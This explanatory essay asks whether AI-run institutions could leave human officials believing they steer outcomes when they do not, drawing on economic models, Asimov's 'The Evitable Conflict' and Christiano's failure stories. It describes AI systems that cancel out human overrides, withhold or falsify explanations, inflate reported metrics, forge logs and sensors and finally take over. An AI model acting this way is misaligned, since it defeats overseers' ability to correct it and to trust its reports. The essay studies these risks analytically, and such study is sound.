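# Could AI-run institutions keep humans believing they still steer outcomes?

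## What it means to steer an institution, and to believe that one does

Organisations increasingly give AI systems work that officials and managers used to do themselves: analysing problems, drawing up options, carrying out the chosen one and reporting on the results. An AI-run institution is an organisation in which AI systems do most of this work while humans still hold office and approve decisions as ministers, directors or board members. Those humans may be unable to tell whether their approvals still shape what happens.

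Suppose the director of a city bus company wants fewer late buses. An AI system sends her a summary of three options in ranked order: rewrite the timetable, move drivers between depots, or drop some stops. She finds the reasoning sensible and approves the first. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and report back, rewrite the timetable and publish it. Three months later, the system that ranked the options reports that late arrivals have fallen by a fifth. The director has every reason to feel that she runs the company, because it did what she approved and the reported result is the one she wanted, but everything would look the same to her if she didn't run it.

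### Steering as making a difference

A director steers an institution if, had she chosen otherwise, the outcome would have changed in the direction she chose. The idea comes from the study of political power. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote the political theorist Brian Barry, for whom power is the ability to "change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been in the direction he desires". This definition depends on a counterfactual, what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, so a record of signed approvals cannot settle whether anyone steered.

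Holding office is clearly different from steering, since someone can have the right to decide and still decide nothing. Being obeyed is easier to confuse with steering. Suppose the director had picked the second option and the agents had moved the drivers exactly as told. If the system had written the same timetable change into all three plans, passengers would have had much the same service whichever plan she chose, so her choice would have made almost no difference despite being fully obeyed. Even an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, can have no effect if the system adjusts its other actions until the outcome is back where it was (compensation).

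People can also be pleased with results they did not bring about. Barry calls the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability if you do try "decisiveness". Lukes and Haglund give the example of Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico gets its way more often without being any more powerful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also excludes luck, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. Someone whose goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow will get what she wants, but she doesn't control the sun. Similarly, if roadworks on the main bus route ended the week after the director signed, some of the fall in late arrivals would have happened anyway.

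What counts as luck is disputed. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who developed Barry's idea, argued that some groups are "systematically lucky", such as capitalists, who get the policies they like without acting because of how society is structured. Lukes and Haglund object that a match which recurs year after year isn't luck in the ordinary sense, and that capitalists constrain politicians through their normal business activity. The dispute matters for AI because a system might reliably satisfy the director without her doing anything. Whether she steers it then depends on why its actions match her wishes. If a change in her wishes would change what the system does, she steers through her preferences alone. If the system's plans merely coincide with her wishes for now, she is lucky, and she will discover this when her wishes and its plans diverge.

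The same test can be applied to the AI. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) defines an AI as having caused a decision if the person would have decided differently without it. One of its examples is a clinician who, using AI image reading, misses a cancer she would have caught unaided. A human and an AI can both pass the test. The bus director may owe her shortlist to the system and still change the company's course by choosing from it, so evidence that AI influences decisions doesn't show that humans have stopped influencing them.

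The test is harder to apply to groups. When nine board members vote unanimously, changing any one vote would not change the result, even though the board decided it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines responsibility by whether an individual had, at some point before the outcome, a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite one. By that standard, a unanimous vote can leave nobody responsible. For steering, it seems more sensible to treat the board as one chooser and ask what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

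People can also steer an institution to different degrees and at different levels. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who has it and what they control. The bus director might decide which depot gets the new drivers but have no effect on whether poor districts keep their buses. They add that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. An institution could therefore end up with nobody steering it, human or machine.

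### Formal and real authority

Economists modeled the director's position long before current AI systems existed. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, real authority usually goes to whoever has the information.

The model has a principal with formal authority and an agent who works for her. They face several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. If the principal knows, she picks her favourite, worth B to her, and overrules the agent where they differ. If only the agent knows, he proposes his own favourite and she rationally approves it. His proposal has some chance of suiting her, and picking blind would be worse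 because at least one project would hurt her badly. If neither knows, no project goes ahead and both get zero.

The agent therefore has real authority when he knows and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1−E)e. Write α for the share of B that she can expect when the agent gets his way; in the simplest version of the model, α is just the chance that both prefer the same project. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, the principal's payoff is

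E·B + (1−E)·e·α·B.

The table sets B to 1 and compares two principals. One informs herself well and has a middling agent, and the other rarely looks and has an excellent agent. The table compares them first when the agent's choices mostly suit the principal, and then when they suit her half the time. The last column sets E to zero and keeps e fixed, to show what each principal would have got without looking at all.

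| Principal | E | e | α | Agent's real authority | Her payoff | Payoff if she never looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mostly uninformed | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Informed | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Mostly uninformed | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Between the first two rows, control over nearly all decisions passes from the principal to the agent, but the principal's results barely change and, if anything, improve slightly. A director who judges her control of the company by how well it is doing will not notice the loss. Barry's terms, luck and decisiveness, fit the last column closely. In the first row, about half of what the principal gets is luck and half is her decisiveness (0.89 against 0.45). In the second row, her decisiveness falls to about half a percentage point.

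The third and fourth rows show what the principal gave up by being uninformed. When the agent's choices stop suiting her, the informed principal's result falls only from 0.89 to 0.85, because she catches most of the bad proposals. The uninformed principal's result falls from about 0.90 to about 0.52. While α stayed high, being informed seemed to have a drawback and no benefit.

The model also explains why a sensible principal would drift from the first row to the second. The gain from a little more attention is (1−αe)B. With α at 0.9, that gain falls from 0.55 when the agent is right about the projects half the time to 0.11 when he almost always is. Since attention takes effort, she ought to look less as the agent gets better, even if no one tricks her. Aghion and Tirole also show that an overloaded principal "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects", and that she is more likely to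 approve a decision after a cursory look when it is more urgent. An AI system that produces many good proposals quickly creates both overload and urgency.

How much of this applies to AI is debatable. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that theories of this kind largely predate modern AI and do not consider organisations where an AI model is one of the decision-makers. Aghion and Tirole's agent is an employee who works harder when his boss interferes less, and we can't assume the same of software. But the payoff formula requires only an agent that often knows more than the principal and whose proposals suit her to some degree.

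In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model an AI and a human agent as rivals for the right to decide. In their model, an organisation that wants its people to keep learning may leave decisions with them, and may even invest less in the AI's reliability, because people who expect the AI to decide have little reason to inform themselves. Keeping people informed can therefore require giving up some AI performance.

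Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI advice, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. He also adds a party that Aghion and Tirole did not need, the vendor. He gave 20 two-option business decisions to commercial models and to two versions of an open model, one from before and one from after its developer trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. He then changed the circumstances to see whether the recommendations would change too. The training made the open model much less able to switch, and the leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Some of that rigidity is desirable, since the same limits block harmful advice. But when a director asks the system to think again and gets the same answer, the reason may be a limit that her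 company did not set and cannot lift. Park worries that without a way to measure such limits, an organisation cannot tell whether it is exercising its own judgement or inheriting the vendor's.

An unread approval is not always a rubber stamp. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who approves because she knows no better from one who deliberately leaves small matters alone and intervenes in large ones. The second keeps her authority over the matters she cares about. They add that a principal who knows nothing can sometimes use her signature as leverage by refusing to sign until the agent has ruled out the harmful options. This works only if she can verify what the agent tells her.

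A rubber stamp is an approval given by someone who lacks the knowledge, time or freedom to refuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a similar list of what reviewers need, adding competence, and warns that routine approval without real scrutiny offers limited protection. Some workplaces deny reviewers these conditions by design. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe jobs that consist of approving decisions a computer has already made, which lend "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process.

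### What reaches the director's desk

A fall in payoff from 0.90 to 0.52 is large enough that a principal who saw it would presumably start asking questions, but the bus director sees only what her reporting channel carries. A reporting channel is the route by which humans learn what happened, whether through dashboards, summaries, audits, sensors or their own eyes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a speedometer, which measures a driver's speed better than her senses do. But a driver with a faulty speedometer and no other cue will speed without knowing it. Chin and colleagues list some ways such sensing fails, including distortion, too little detail and indicators that lag behind events. The bus company's channel has a further problem, because the system that chose the plan also wrote the report on it.

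The channel mostly carries proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about, as reported crime is for safety. Late arrivals are a proxy for passengers getting to work on time, but a new timetable that allows ten more minutes for every trip will reduce late arrivals without any bus going faster. Every figure in the director's report can be accurate even if what she wanted to improve has not improved.

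The director might still stand at a bus stop one morning and see for herself. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this less certain to help. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who knows better always overrules the agent, but a director with automation bias approves despite the evidence, so her real E is lower than her hours of reading would suggest.

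### Who holds the belief

People who believe that humans are in charge of an institution base that belief on different evidence. Those who sign off on its decisions are closest to the facts. The bus director knows how long she spent on the three options and whether she could have explained her choice to anyone. She may still be under what psychologists call the illusion of control, the belief that one's actions affect a result that does not depend on them, but she knows enough to suspect it.

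Owners, boards and ministers above the director see that she signed but seldom see how she reached her decision. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar pattern in ordinary companies without AI: shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Each level can take a signature from the level below as proof that somebody checked the decision. Manheim and Homewood draw on management research that distinguishes oversight by boards, which rests on indirect observation, from control, which includes the capacity to act directly. If a board observes only the director's approvals, it learns nothing about the system that she did not already know.

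*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats elected officials, administrative supervisors and the public alike as principals who delegate to AI, cannot watch it work and have to infer its performance from outcomes. Citizens have the fewest outcomes to go on and the least time to study them, so they rely on seeing that a person holds the post. This reliance is much older than computers. In *The English Constitution*, the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot divided the institutions of government into "dignified" parts, which keep the population's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. On his account, a public could revere the dignified parts for a long time while the efficient parts ruled it.

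One of these groups can be wrong while another is right. A clerk who approves hundreds of cases a day may know that she changes nothing, while her minister assures parliament that a human makes every decision. The minister and anyone who trusts him are then mistaken, and asking the clerk would correct them.

### Where a false belief comes from

A false belief in human control can arise without anyone intending it. In the drift in Aghion and Tirole's model, for example, everyone is honest, including the agent. As the agent improves and the principal gets busier, the principal reasonably decides each month to check a little less, and sees no warning in the results.

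The belief that humans are in control can also be convenient. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that prescribe such oversight and compares them with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Green explains the policies' persistence partly by who benefits from them. They give a "false sense of security" to governments that want to adopt an algorithm, and they let vendors and agencies shift blame for its mistakes to the human operator. The belief can survive without anyone lying if the people who could check whether oversight works would gain nothing from learning that it doesn't.

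Finally, an AI system might produce the belief on purpose. This can mean only that the system selects its reports for their effect on the humans' confidence, and would change them if they stopped securing approval. Human advisers can use the same methods. Park summarises the economics of persuasion, in which a party with private information can steer a decision-maker by choosing what to reveal, and notes that an AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs exerts influence in the same way. Honest summaries also leave things out, so a director who finds an omission in her report cannot conclude from that alone that the system was trying to keep her confidence.

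The three conditions need different remedies. Time and independent information would help a director who has drifted out of the habit of checking. They would do little for an agency that prefers not to know, because it would leave the information unread. If a system shapes its reports to keep the director confident, more reports from it could make her position worse. The same office could also pass through all three conditions. An overworked director might stop checking and come to like the arrangement, and the company might then train the next version of the system on which of its reports she approved.

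## Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict": executives whose disobedience changes nothing

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), executives overrule the machines whenever they like, but doing so changes nothing. The story first appeared in a science fiction magazine in June 1950. It is probably the first full description of a situation in which humans hold every office while machines decide what happens.

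### Four small failures

The story takes place in 2052. Four giant computers called the Machines, one for each region, plan the world economy. They only advise, and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, says, "There is no way the Machine can enforce obedience to its dictates." People follow the advice because it works so well that famine and waste have disappeared. The Machines count as robots, so they obey Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction.

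Then a few things go slightly wrong, though the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain miss their output, and a food plant at Tientsin in China lays off workers. The Machines' head of research tells Byerley that no human can check them, because they were developed in ten steps, with each artificial brain doing the calculations for a more complicated one. Byerley has the steel figures fed back to the Machine and asks it to explain the discrepancy. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

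He then visits his four regional deputies, who have different ideas about who is in charge. Ching, in Shanghai, calls his job largely "a sinecure" and seems content with that. Szegeczowska, in Geneva, says her post is not difficult and nobody expects much of her. Ngoma, who runs the Tropics, thinks of the Machine as "just a laborsaving device" that his people could do without. Mackenzie, in Ottawa, prides himself on knowing robotics and insists that the Machine is "only a tool after all", since humans still have to think of the questions. If the story's ending is right, Mackenzie is among the most mistaken of the four, even though he has the most technical knowledge.

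Each deputy can also explain away the failure in his or her own region. Ching blames the growing complexity of the food industry, although waste has risen from about 0.001 per cent of output to nearly 0.1 per cent. Ngoma blames an engineer called Villafranca, whose faulty calculations led to a cave-in. Szegeczowska suspects that the company running the mines never consulted its Machine. The explanations are all reasonable, and only Byerley looks at the four cases together.

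Byerley concludes that the failures are sabotage. Several of the people behind them belong to the Society for Humanity, whose members resent taking direction from Machines. He thinks they are ignoring good advice to discredit it, and he plans to outlaw the Society. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist he has asked for help, tells him that he has misunderstood. Executives can ignore the Machines, but the Machines have already taken their disobedience into account.

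### How to cancel an override

According to Calvin, the Machine uses every departure from its instructions as data for the next one. It learns how far each executive strays and in which direction, then biases its instructions so that his disobedience produces the Machine's intended result.

Suppose a factory manager cuts every order by 10 per cent, and the machine advising her wants 100 units. It tells her to order 111, and she orders about 100. She has overruled the machine and nobody has stopped her. In general,

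outcome = human action + machine action.

The machine action here is the instruction, 111, and the human action is the change the manager makes to it, about −11. If the machine sets its own action to the target minus the human action it expects, the outcome becomes

target + (human action − expected human action).

In this formula, only the part of the manager's behaviour that the machine failed to predict can change the result, so a habit has no effect, however large it is. The table covers five months and assumes that the machine always expects her to repeat the previous month's cut.

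| Month | Cut the machine expects | Instruction | Cut she makes | Units ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 2 | 10% | 111 | 10% | 100 |
| 3 | 10% | 111 | 25% | 83 |
| 4 | 25% | 133 | 25% | 100 |
| 5 | 25% | 133 | 0% | 133 |

Each change in her habits affects the order for only one month. In the fifth month she does exactly what she is told and orders a third too much, because the instruction was written for a disobedient manager. A log of her decisions would show that the company honoured every override. But an institution can honour all of its managers' overrides without being steered by them. This company would end up ordering the same 100 units a month whether she had always cut the instructed amount by 25 per cent or by 10 per cent.

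Rolling dice would keep her unpredictable, but the machine would still set the average order. It would help her more to have information the machine lacks. If she cuts an order because she has just seen water coming through the warehouse roof, the machine can't predict the cut, and the cut is also a good decision. An informed principal has the same advantage in Aghion and Tirole's model, where real authority depends on who has the information.

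Asimov's Machines have to predict what executives will do because they give their advice before the executives act. AI agents that carry out a human's decision can see it before they respond. Suppose the bus director overrides her system and sends two extra buses to a poor district. The agents send them, then thin out another route through the same district until the district has as many departures as before. Even an override they hadn't predicted would not change the outcome, as long as they had enough other buses to move. This kind of compensation could also defeat an audit in which someone changes a decision and observes the result.

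Not all compensation is a loss of human control, though. If head office chose the target of 100 units and the manager keeps cutting the orders, the machine is enforcing one human's decision over another's. Humans lose their influence over the result when nobody can change the target. In the story, the target is the good of humanity as the Machines calculate it, and no official has the power to revise it.

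### Silence to spare people's feelings

If the Machines correct for disobedience, it can't have caused the failures that puzzle Byerley. His own reasoning also rules out faulty Machines and false data, so Calvin concludes that the Machines intended the failures. The First Law, applied to humanity as a whole, requires them to prevent economic disaster, and the most likely cause of disaster would be their own destruction. They therefore arrange small losses that move their opponents out of important jobs, hurting each one as little as possible.

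The same law explains the reply about the steel. Calvin points out that the Machine did not deny that there was an explanation. It declined to give one because learning that the Machines run the world "may make us unhappy and may hurt our pride", which would be a harm. In "Evidence", the story just before this one, she similarly argued that a robot in high office would step down after a decent term, because it could not hurt people by letting them know that a robot had ruled them. She suspects that Byerley was such a robot, but nobody can prove it because he arranged for his body to be atomised when he died.

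A kind motive for hiding the truth makes it harder to get, because asking more urgently only shows how much the answer would hurt. Such a motive may also excuse lying. Villafranca, an engineer, swore that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its first answer had been different. If he was telling the truth, the Machine gave him a false answer that brought down part of a canal, then gave the correct one when others checked his work. Some AI developers now write honesty rules for their models that are meant to exclude even kind falsehoods.

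Byerley protests that mankind "has lost its own say in its future", and Calvin answers that it never had any, having always been at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. She overlooks that the Machines adjust to cancel out disobedience. A storm may sink a ship whatever the captain does, but it doesn't shift to counter his steering. People at the mercy of blind forces could therefore sometimes change the outcome, and could learn from their failures how to change it more.

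### How Calvin finds out

Calvin works out what the Machines are doing without a document or confession. Byerley had been asking who caused the failures, but she looks at who lost by them: "These men, I might point out, have all done badly." Villafranca has resigned, the mining company is selling Almaden, and World Steel's directors are losing control of the industry. Another member of the Society, Vrasayana, has lost his chemical plant to a more efficient competitor.

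This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both theories predict that the Society's members would do badly. Byerley's explanation is that people who ignore the best advice naturally get worse results. The details favour Calvin a little. Nobody accuses Vrasayana of disobeying the Machine, and Ching was surprised that it never warned Vrasayana to modernise his plant or merge it with another. Villafranca says he obeyed. But we don't learn how many members of the Society kept their positions, and a club of powerful industrialists will have members near most industrial failures. Calvin calls her theory a guess, based on a lifetime's experience with robots.

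She does predict that Byerley will meet trouble at every turn if he tries to outlaw the Society, but the story ends before he tries. Even if he had met trouble, there would have been room for doubt, because the Society's members were rich and influential enough to cause it themselves.

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people discover that they are not in control only because the machinery breaks down, which Asimov's executives cannot expect because their Machines work. Forster's humanity lives underground in an apparatus that supplies food, air and conversation. A Central Committee announces changes, such as the abolition of the respirators people need to visit the surface, but the narrator says it was "no more the cause of them" than kings were the cause of war. It gave way to pressures whose origin nobody knew. When the music develops a fault, people complain to the Committee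 of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward their complaints to the Central Committee, which accepts personal complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. The narrator says that "no one confessed the Machine was out of hand." All this happens without the Machine having a plan or a model of its users. Nobody understands the whole of it, and people adapt to each new defect until the beds stop arriving and then everything stops.

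### From a coherent mechanism to a real one

Fiction can show that a mechanism is coherent but not that it is likely. Asimov could stipulate that the Machines predict people accurately, control enough of the economy to offset what people do, and never make mistakes, but real systems would have to achieve all three.

The Machines' method of compensating for disobedience also works in a formal model of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who wants someone's final estimate to land on a target. The person averages the advice with her own first view, weighting each by how much she trusts it. If she trusts both equally and starts at 80 when the adviser wants 100, the adviser says 120, so her first view has no effect on the result. The model also lets her consult an AI assistant. If she always consults it and the adviser can predict its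 answer, the adviser offsets that too and still hits the target exactly. The adviser misses only when it can't tell whether she will consult the assistant or can't fully predict the answer.

The model assumes she takes the advice at face value. If she noticed that the advice always ran high, she would start discounting it, and the adviser would have to estimate her behaviour again. Prediction was also imperfect in the small experiment that accompanies the model, in which 69 people made forecasts about city services. A simple counteracting rule reduced their average error but did not remove it. The rule assumed that people would give their own first judgement no weight, but in rounds with two AI advisers they gave it about a third of the weight.

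Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, 2022) tested something close to Calvin's mechanism. Participants answered questions such as which period a painting came from, saw advice presented as an AI's, and could then revise their answers, which they did only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these responses and used it to overstate the confidence of the advice without changing the recommended answer. Final accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks, and among British participants judging paintings it was 8.5 points higher than with the unaltered advice. The researchers concede that "the AI can mislead the user" and do not propose the method for practical use.

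Exaggeration can easily backfire. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), overconfident advice led people to accept wrong answers, and underconfident advice led them to reject right ones. Both made the joint results worse. Vodrahalli and colleagues got a different result, most likely because they fitted their exaggeration to measured behaviour and used advice that was generally more accurate than the people receiving it.

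Some operations researchers now want business software to allow for disobedience. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes the probability that a human will follow the machine, and lets the machine withhold advice when it matters little. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, according to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021), warehouse packers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Some of these departures were improvements, because the packers knew which items could fold. A new version of the algorithm anticipated the departures and changed the instructions to give packers less reason to depart from them. In a field experiment, packers switched to a larger box for 23.8 per cent of the targeted packages, down from 29.5 per cent, and packed them faster. The software predicted disobedience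 but did little to compensate for it, and mainly made it less likely.

Most such software does not predict whether people will disobey it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, observe that designers usually assume people will carry out recommendations exactly. They cite a field experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants overrode the software 71 per cent of the time and reduced profitability by almost 6 per cent. Those overrides plainly changed the outcome, though they raised profits on newer products, where the merchants probably knew things missing from the sales history. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that even rare departures can ruin the performance of a tool designed for perfect obedience, which gives a well-meaning engineer a good reason to make the software correct for disobedience.

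## Christiano's failure stories: systems rewarded for good-looking results

Asimov's Machines hide what they are doing because the truth would hurt people. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want), has written two stories in which the reports humans receive become false without any such motive. In these stories, people train AI systems to produce results that look good, and the systems keep getting better at this until the results look good whatever is happening.

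The first story, in Part I of Christiano's 2019 LessWrong essay *What failure looks like*, starts from the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to measure whether someone is getting richer on paper than whether they are gaining control over resources. Organisations already favour the measurable goal in each pair. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this preference, because it can search a huge number of strategies for whatever raises the score.

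He then follows several institutions as their proxies fail. Police forces drive down complaints, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Companies make profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. The companies' investors try to use their growing wealth to affect the world, but they end up "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact". Such an investor freely decides where her money goes and constantly receives evidence that it made a difference, so she believes she is steering outcomes when she is not.

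People try to repair the proxies, and for a while they succeed. Then the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand that job to AI systems as well, which again learn by trial and error to satisfy something measurable. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Much of the public would have a vague sense of it, while well-informed people would honestly disagree, because for some time everybody really would be getting richer. Part II of the essay, about AI systems that try to expand their own influence, describes a more abrupt ending, in which military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens.

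### From judging plans to judging results

Christiano published a longer, more detailed story about this process in 2021. AI systems start running factories, warehouses and investment funds, and designing drones for the army. At first people can follow what is going on. Then the designs become too complex, and nobody can say what the robots in a factory are doing or why one design is better than another. So people judge results instead of plans. Shareholders get their money, the cities survive the army's war games, and the numbers in people's accounts go up.

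Some of the early results are fraudulent. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make everything look fine.

The humans respond sensibly when they discover a fraud, heavily penalizing the system responsible in training. They also correct false audit figures, audit the auditors, and check on the city by satellite. If someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others still record what happens. The systems learn to treat this quarter's figures as only an indication of the real target, which also requires that nothing look suspicious next year. These measures work for a long time, and crude cheating disappears because nobody deploys carelessly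 trained systems any more.

Meanwhile, AI systems have begun to build and run the sensors. The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and the only way to find out whether one is making widgets or weapons is to ask another AI system. Human chief executives now do little except decide how to delegate. They can "talk as if they understand what's going on" only because AI assistants give them their talking points. Such an executive could answer a board's questions fluently, and the board would probably conclude that somebody understood the company.

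Warnings also stop being useful. For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a particular danger is real, and people act on what they learn. But a system trained to find frightening stories will always find one, and people gradually lose the ability to tell which are real. When they investigate, some AI auditors report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way a human would understand.

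In the end, the whole system for detecting problems fails, and no report shows it. Machines build weaknesses into the sensors or destroy them, seize the data centres, and replace the records with ones that always show good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. As in the war game, but on a much larger scale, the outgoing messages stay positive.

### Why no system needs to want to deceive

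Developers who can't judge a system's decisions can still train it by its results. They let it act, score the measured results, and adjust it to make high-scoring actions more likely. A real improvement and a convincing imitation of one get the same score, so training favours whichever is easier to produce.

Suppose the bus director's system has 100 hours of agents' work to spend each month, and its developer scores it on the improvement in punctuality that appears in her report. Work on the buses has diminishing returns, so that x hours produce a real improvement of 20√x points. An hour spent on the report instead, perhaps relabelling late trips as cancelled ones, adds p points to the figure and does nothing for passengers. The reported improvement is then

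20√x + p(100 − x).

The score is highest when 100/p² hours go into the buses, or all 100 if p is below 1. The table shows the company at three stages like those in Christiano's story.

| Stage | Points per hour spent on the report (p) | Hours on buses | Hours on the report | Real improvement | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the report | 2 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 250 |
| Audits and new sensors | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
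| AI builds and runs the sensors | 5 | 4 | 96 | 40 | 520 |

The audits double the real improvement, but the reported figure falls from 250 to 200, so a director who saw only the last column would conclude that the audits had been a mistake. By the third stage, the system has become so good at altering the figure that the buses get only four hours of work a month, yet the report looks better than at any earlier stage.

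This can happen even if the system doesn't want to mislead her. If the developer tries many versions and keeps the highest scorers, a version that spends all its time on the buses will score 200 in the third stage and lose to one that scores 520. The change comes at p = 1, because the hundredth hour of work on the buses adds about one point. Above that, the system scores higher if it moves some of its time from the buses to the report. The numbers are invented, and p would stay low if the director could count late buses in a way the system couldn't affect.

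The same problem arises in ordinary workplaces. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on a 1991 proof by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy. It argues that training an AI on a limited set of measures is an exact instance of this, and that the distortion grows as systems get more tools, because the ways work can be good or bad multiply faster than anyone can write checks for them. But the paper assumes that multiplication as an axiom, so its proof doesn't establish whether real checks will fall behind. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives an even simpler model, in which an agent that earns any bonus for an unverified claim does best by reporting success, whatever happened. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research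 Systems* (2026), this literature commonly finds that the gap between a proxy and the real goal widens under pressure and is "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent".

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, explained why punishing each fraud might not solve the problem, though it seems to for a while in the 2021 story. If a system breaks a server and gets a low score for it, it might learn to leave servers alone, or to make sure that no human ever gives it a low score for the damage. Both lessons avoid the penalty, and he thought it very unclear which one training would teach. In his examples of the second lesson, which get harder and harder to catch, a system might flatter the person scoring it, write code that misleads her tests, forge the logs, or alter the server so that a remote investigator would find nothing wrong.

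An audience member proposed that an AI could treat each score as evidence of what people want rather than as the goal. Such a system would have little reason to forge a score, since a forged score contains no information about what people want. Christiano answered that the result would then depend on the system's initial assumptions about people's wishes and on how it interpreted the evidence. He called his conclusions speculative, put their likelihood in the tens of per cent, and expected laboratory experiments to give clear warning if the problem was real.

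A reader of the 2021 story asked why some inspection system wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing all the others. Christiano replied that if an AI could explain the danger in a way humans could follow, people would already have trained one to do so. The story depends on the machines' plans not looking clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every hidden problem. He said this was one of the main ways the story is more pessimistic than his own expectations.

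### Fear and resignation

Many of the people in the 2021 story are frightened and know they don't understand what is happening. Most have no idea what they are invested in. Defence officials can't imagine what a war would look like. Christiano compares them to passengers on a train that is already too fast to jump off and is still accelerating. Early on, they know they could shut everything down and let experts study the factories, but a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals, and AI systems can show them good forecasts of what that would mean. Life is also very pleasant, with beautiful new homes and great products. In the end, people resign themselves to staying on the train, and most of them are happy.

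The passengers therefore differ from the investor in the 2019 essay, who thinks she is changing the world. They think things are going well, but they need not think they are steering. Their one belief about their own control is that they could still stop the train. This is true at first, but nobody tests it, because testing it would mean stopping, and no report records when it becomes false. Anyone who still believed it near the end would be wrong, though they once had good reason to believe it.

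Christiano doesn't present the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He guesses that the story might lie around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He expects a better outcome mainly because he thinks people in that position would have a long time, measured by how much work they could get done, and would make much more progress on the problem than they do in the story. He also considers it fairly unrealistic that the systems would keep pursuing exactly what training had rewarded. If they had picked up other goals, he would expect the failure to come somewhat earlier.

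### Would the middle of the story last?

In the comments under the 2019 essay, the researcher Carl Shulman questioned Christiano's claim that developers could probably avoid building AI that kills people by training it to do things that lead to videos people find acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how an AI trained this way might reprogram the camera, and asked whether he was now confident that no company would build such an AI.

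Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting a camera leave hints along the way, which a weaker AI could recognise and give a low score. He therefore expected people to prevent the crudest tampering until quite late, even if they failed to solve alignment. In his median outcome, people solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

Shulman thought this middle state was unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as Facebook's manipulation of its users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo things, they would go on to lose nearly everything. He expected the world to reach one extreme or the other, but he could imagine a patchwork in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control.

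Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that a somewhat aligned system might also aim at the wrong thing when people asked it to solve alignment. Its help would be safe if people could check its solutions, but then supervising AI would already be relatively easy. The view of Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was closer to Shulman's. He expected Part I's problem to be solved by default, because people could use AI to improve their own reasoning as the systems became more capable.

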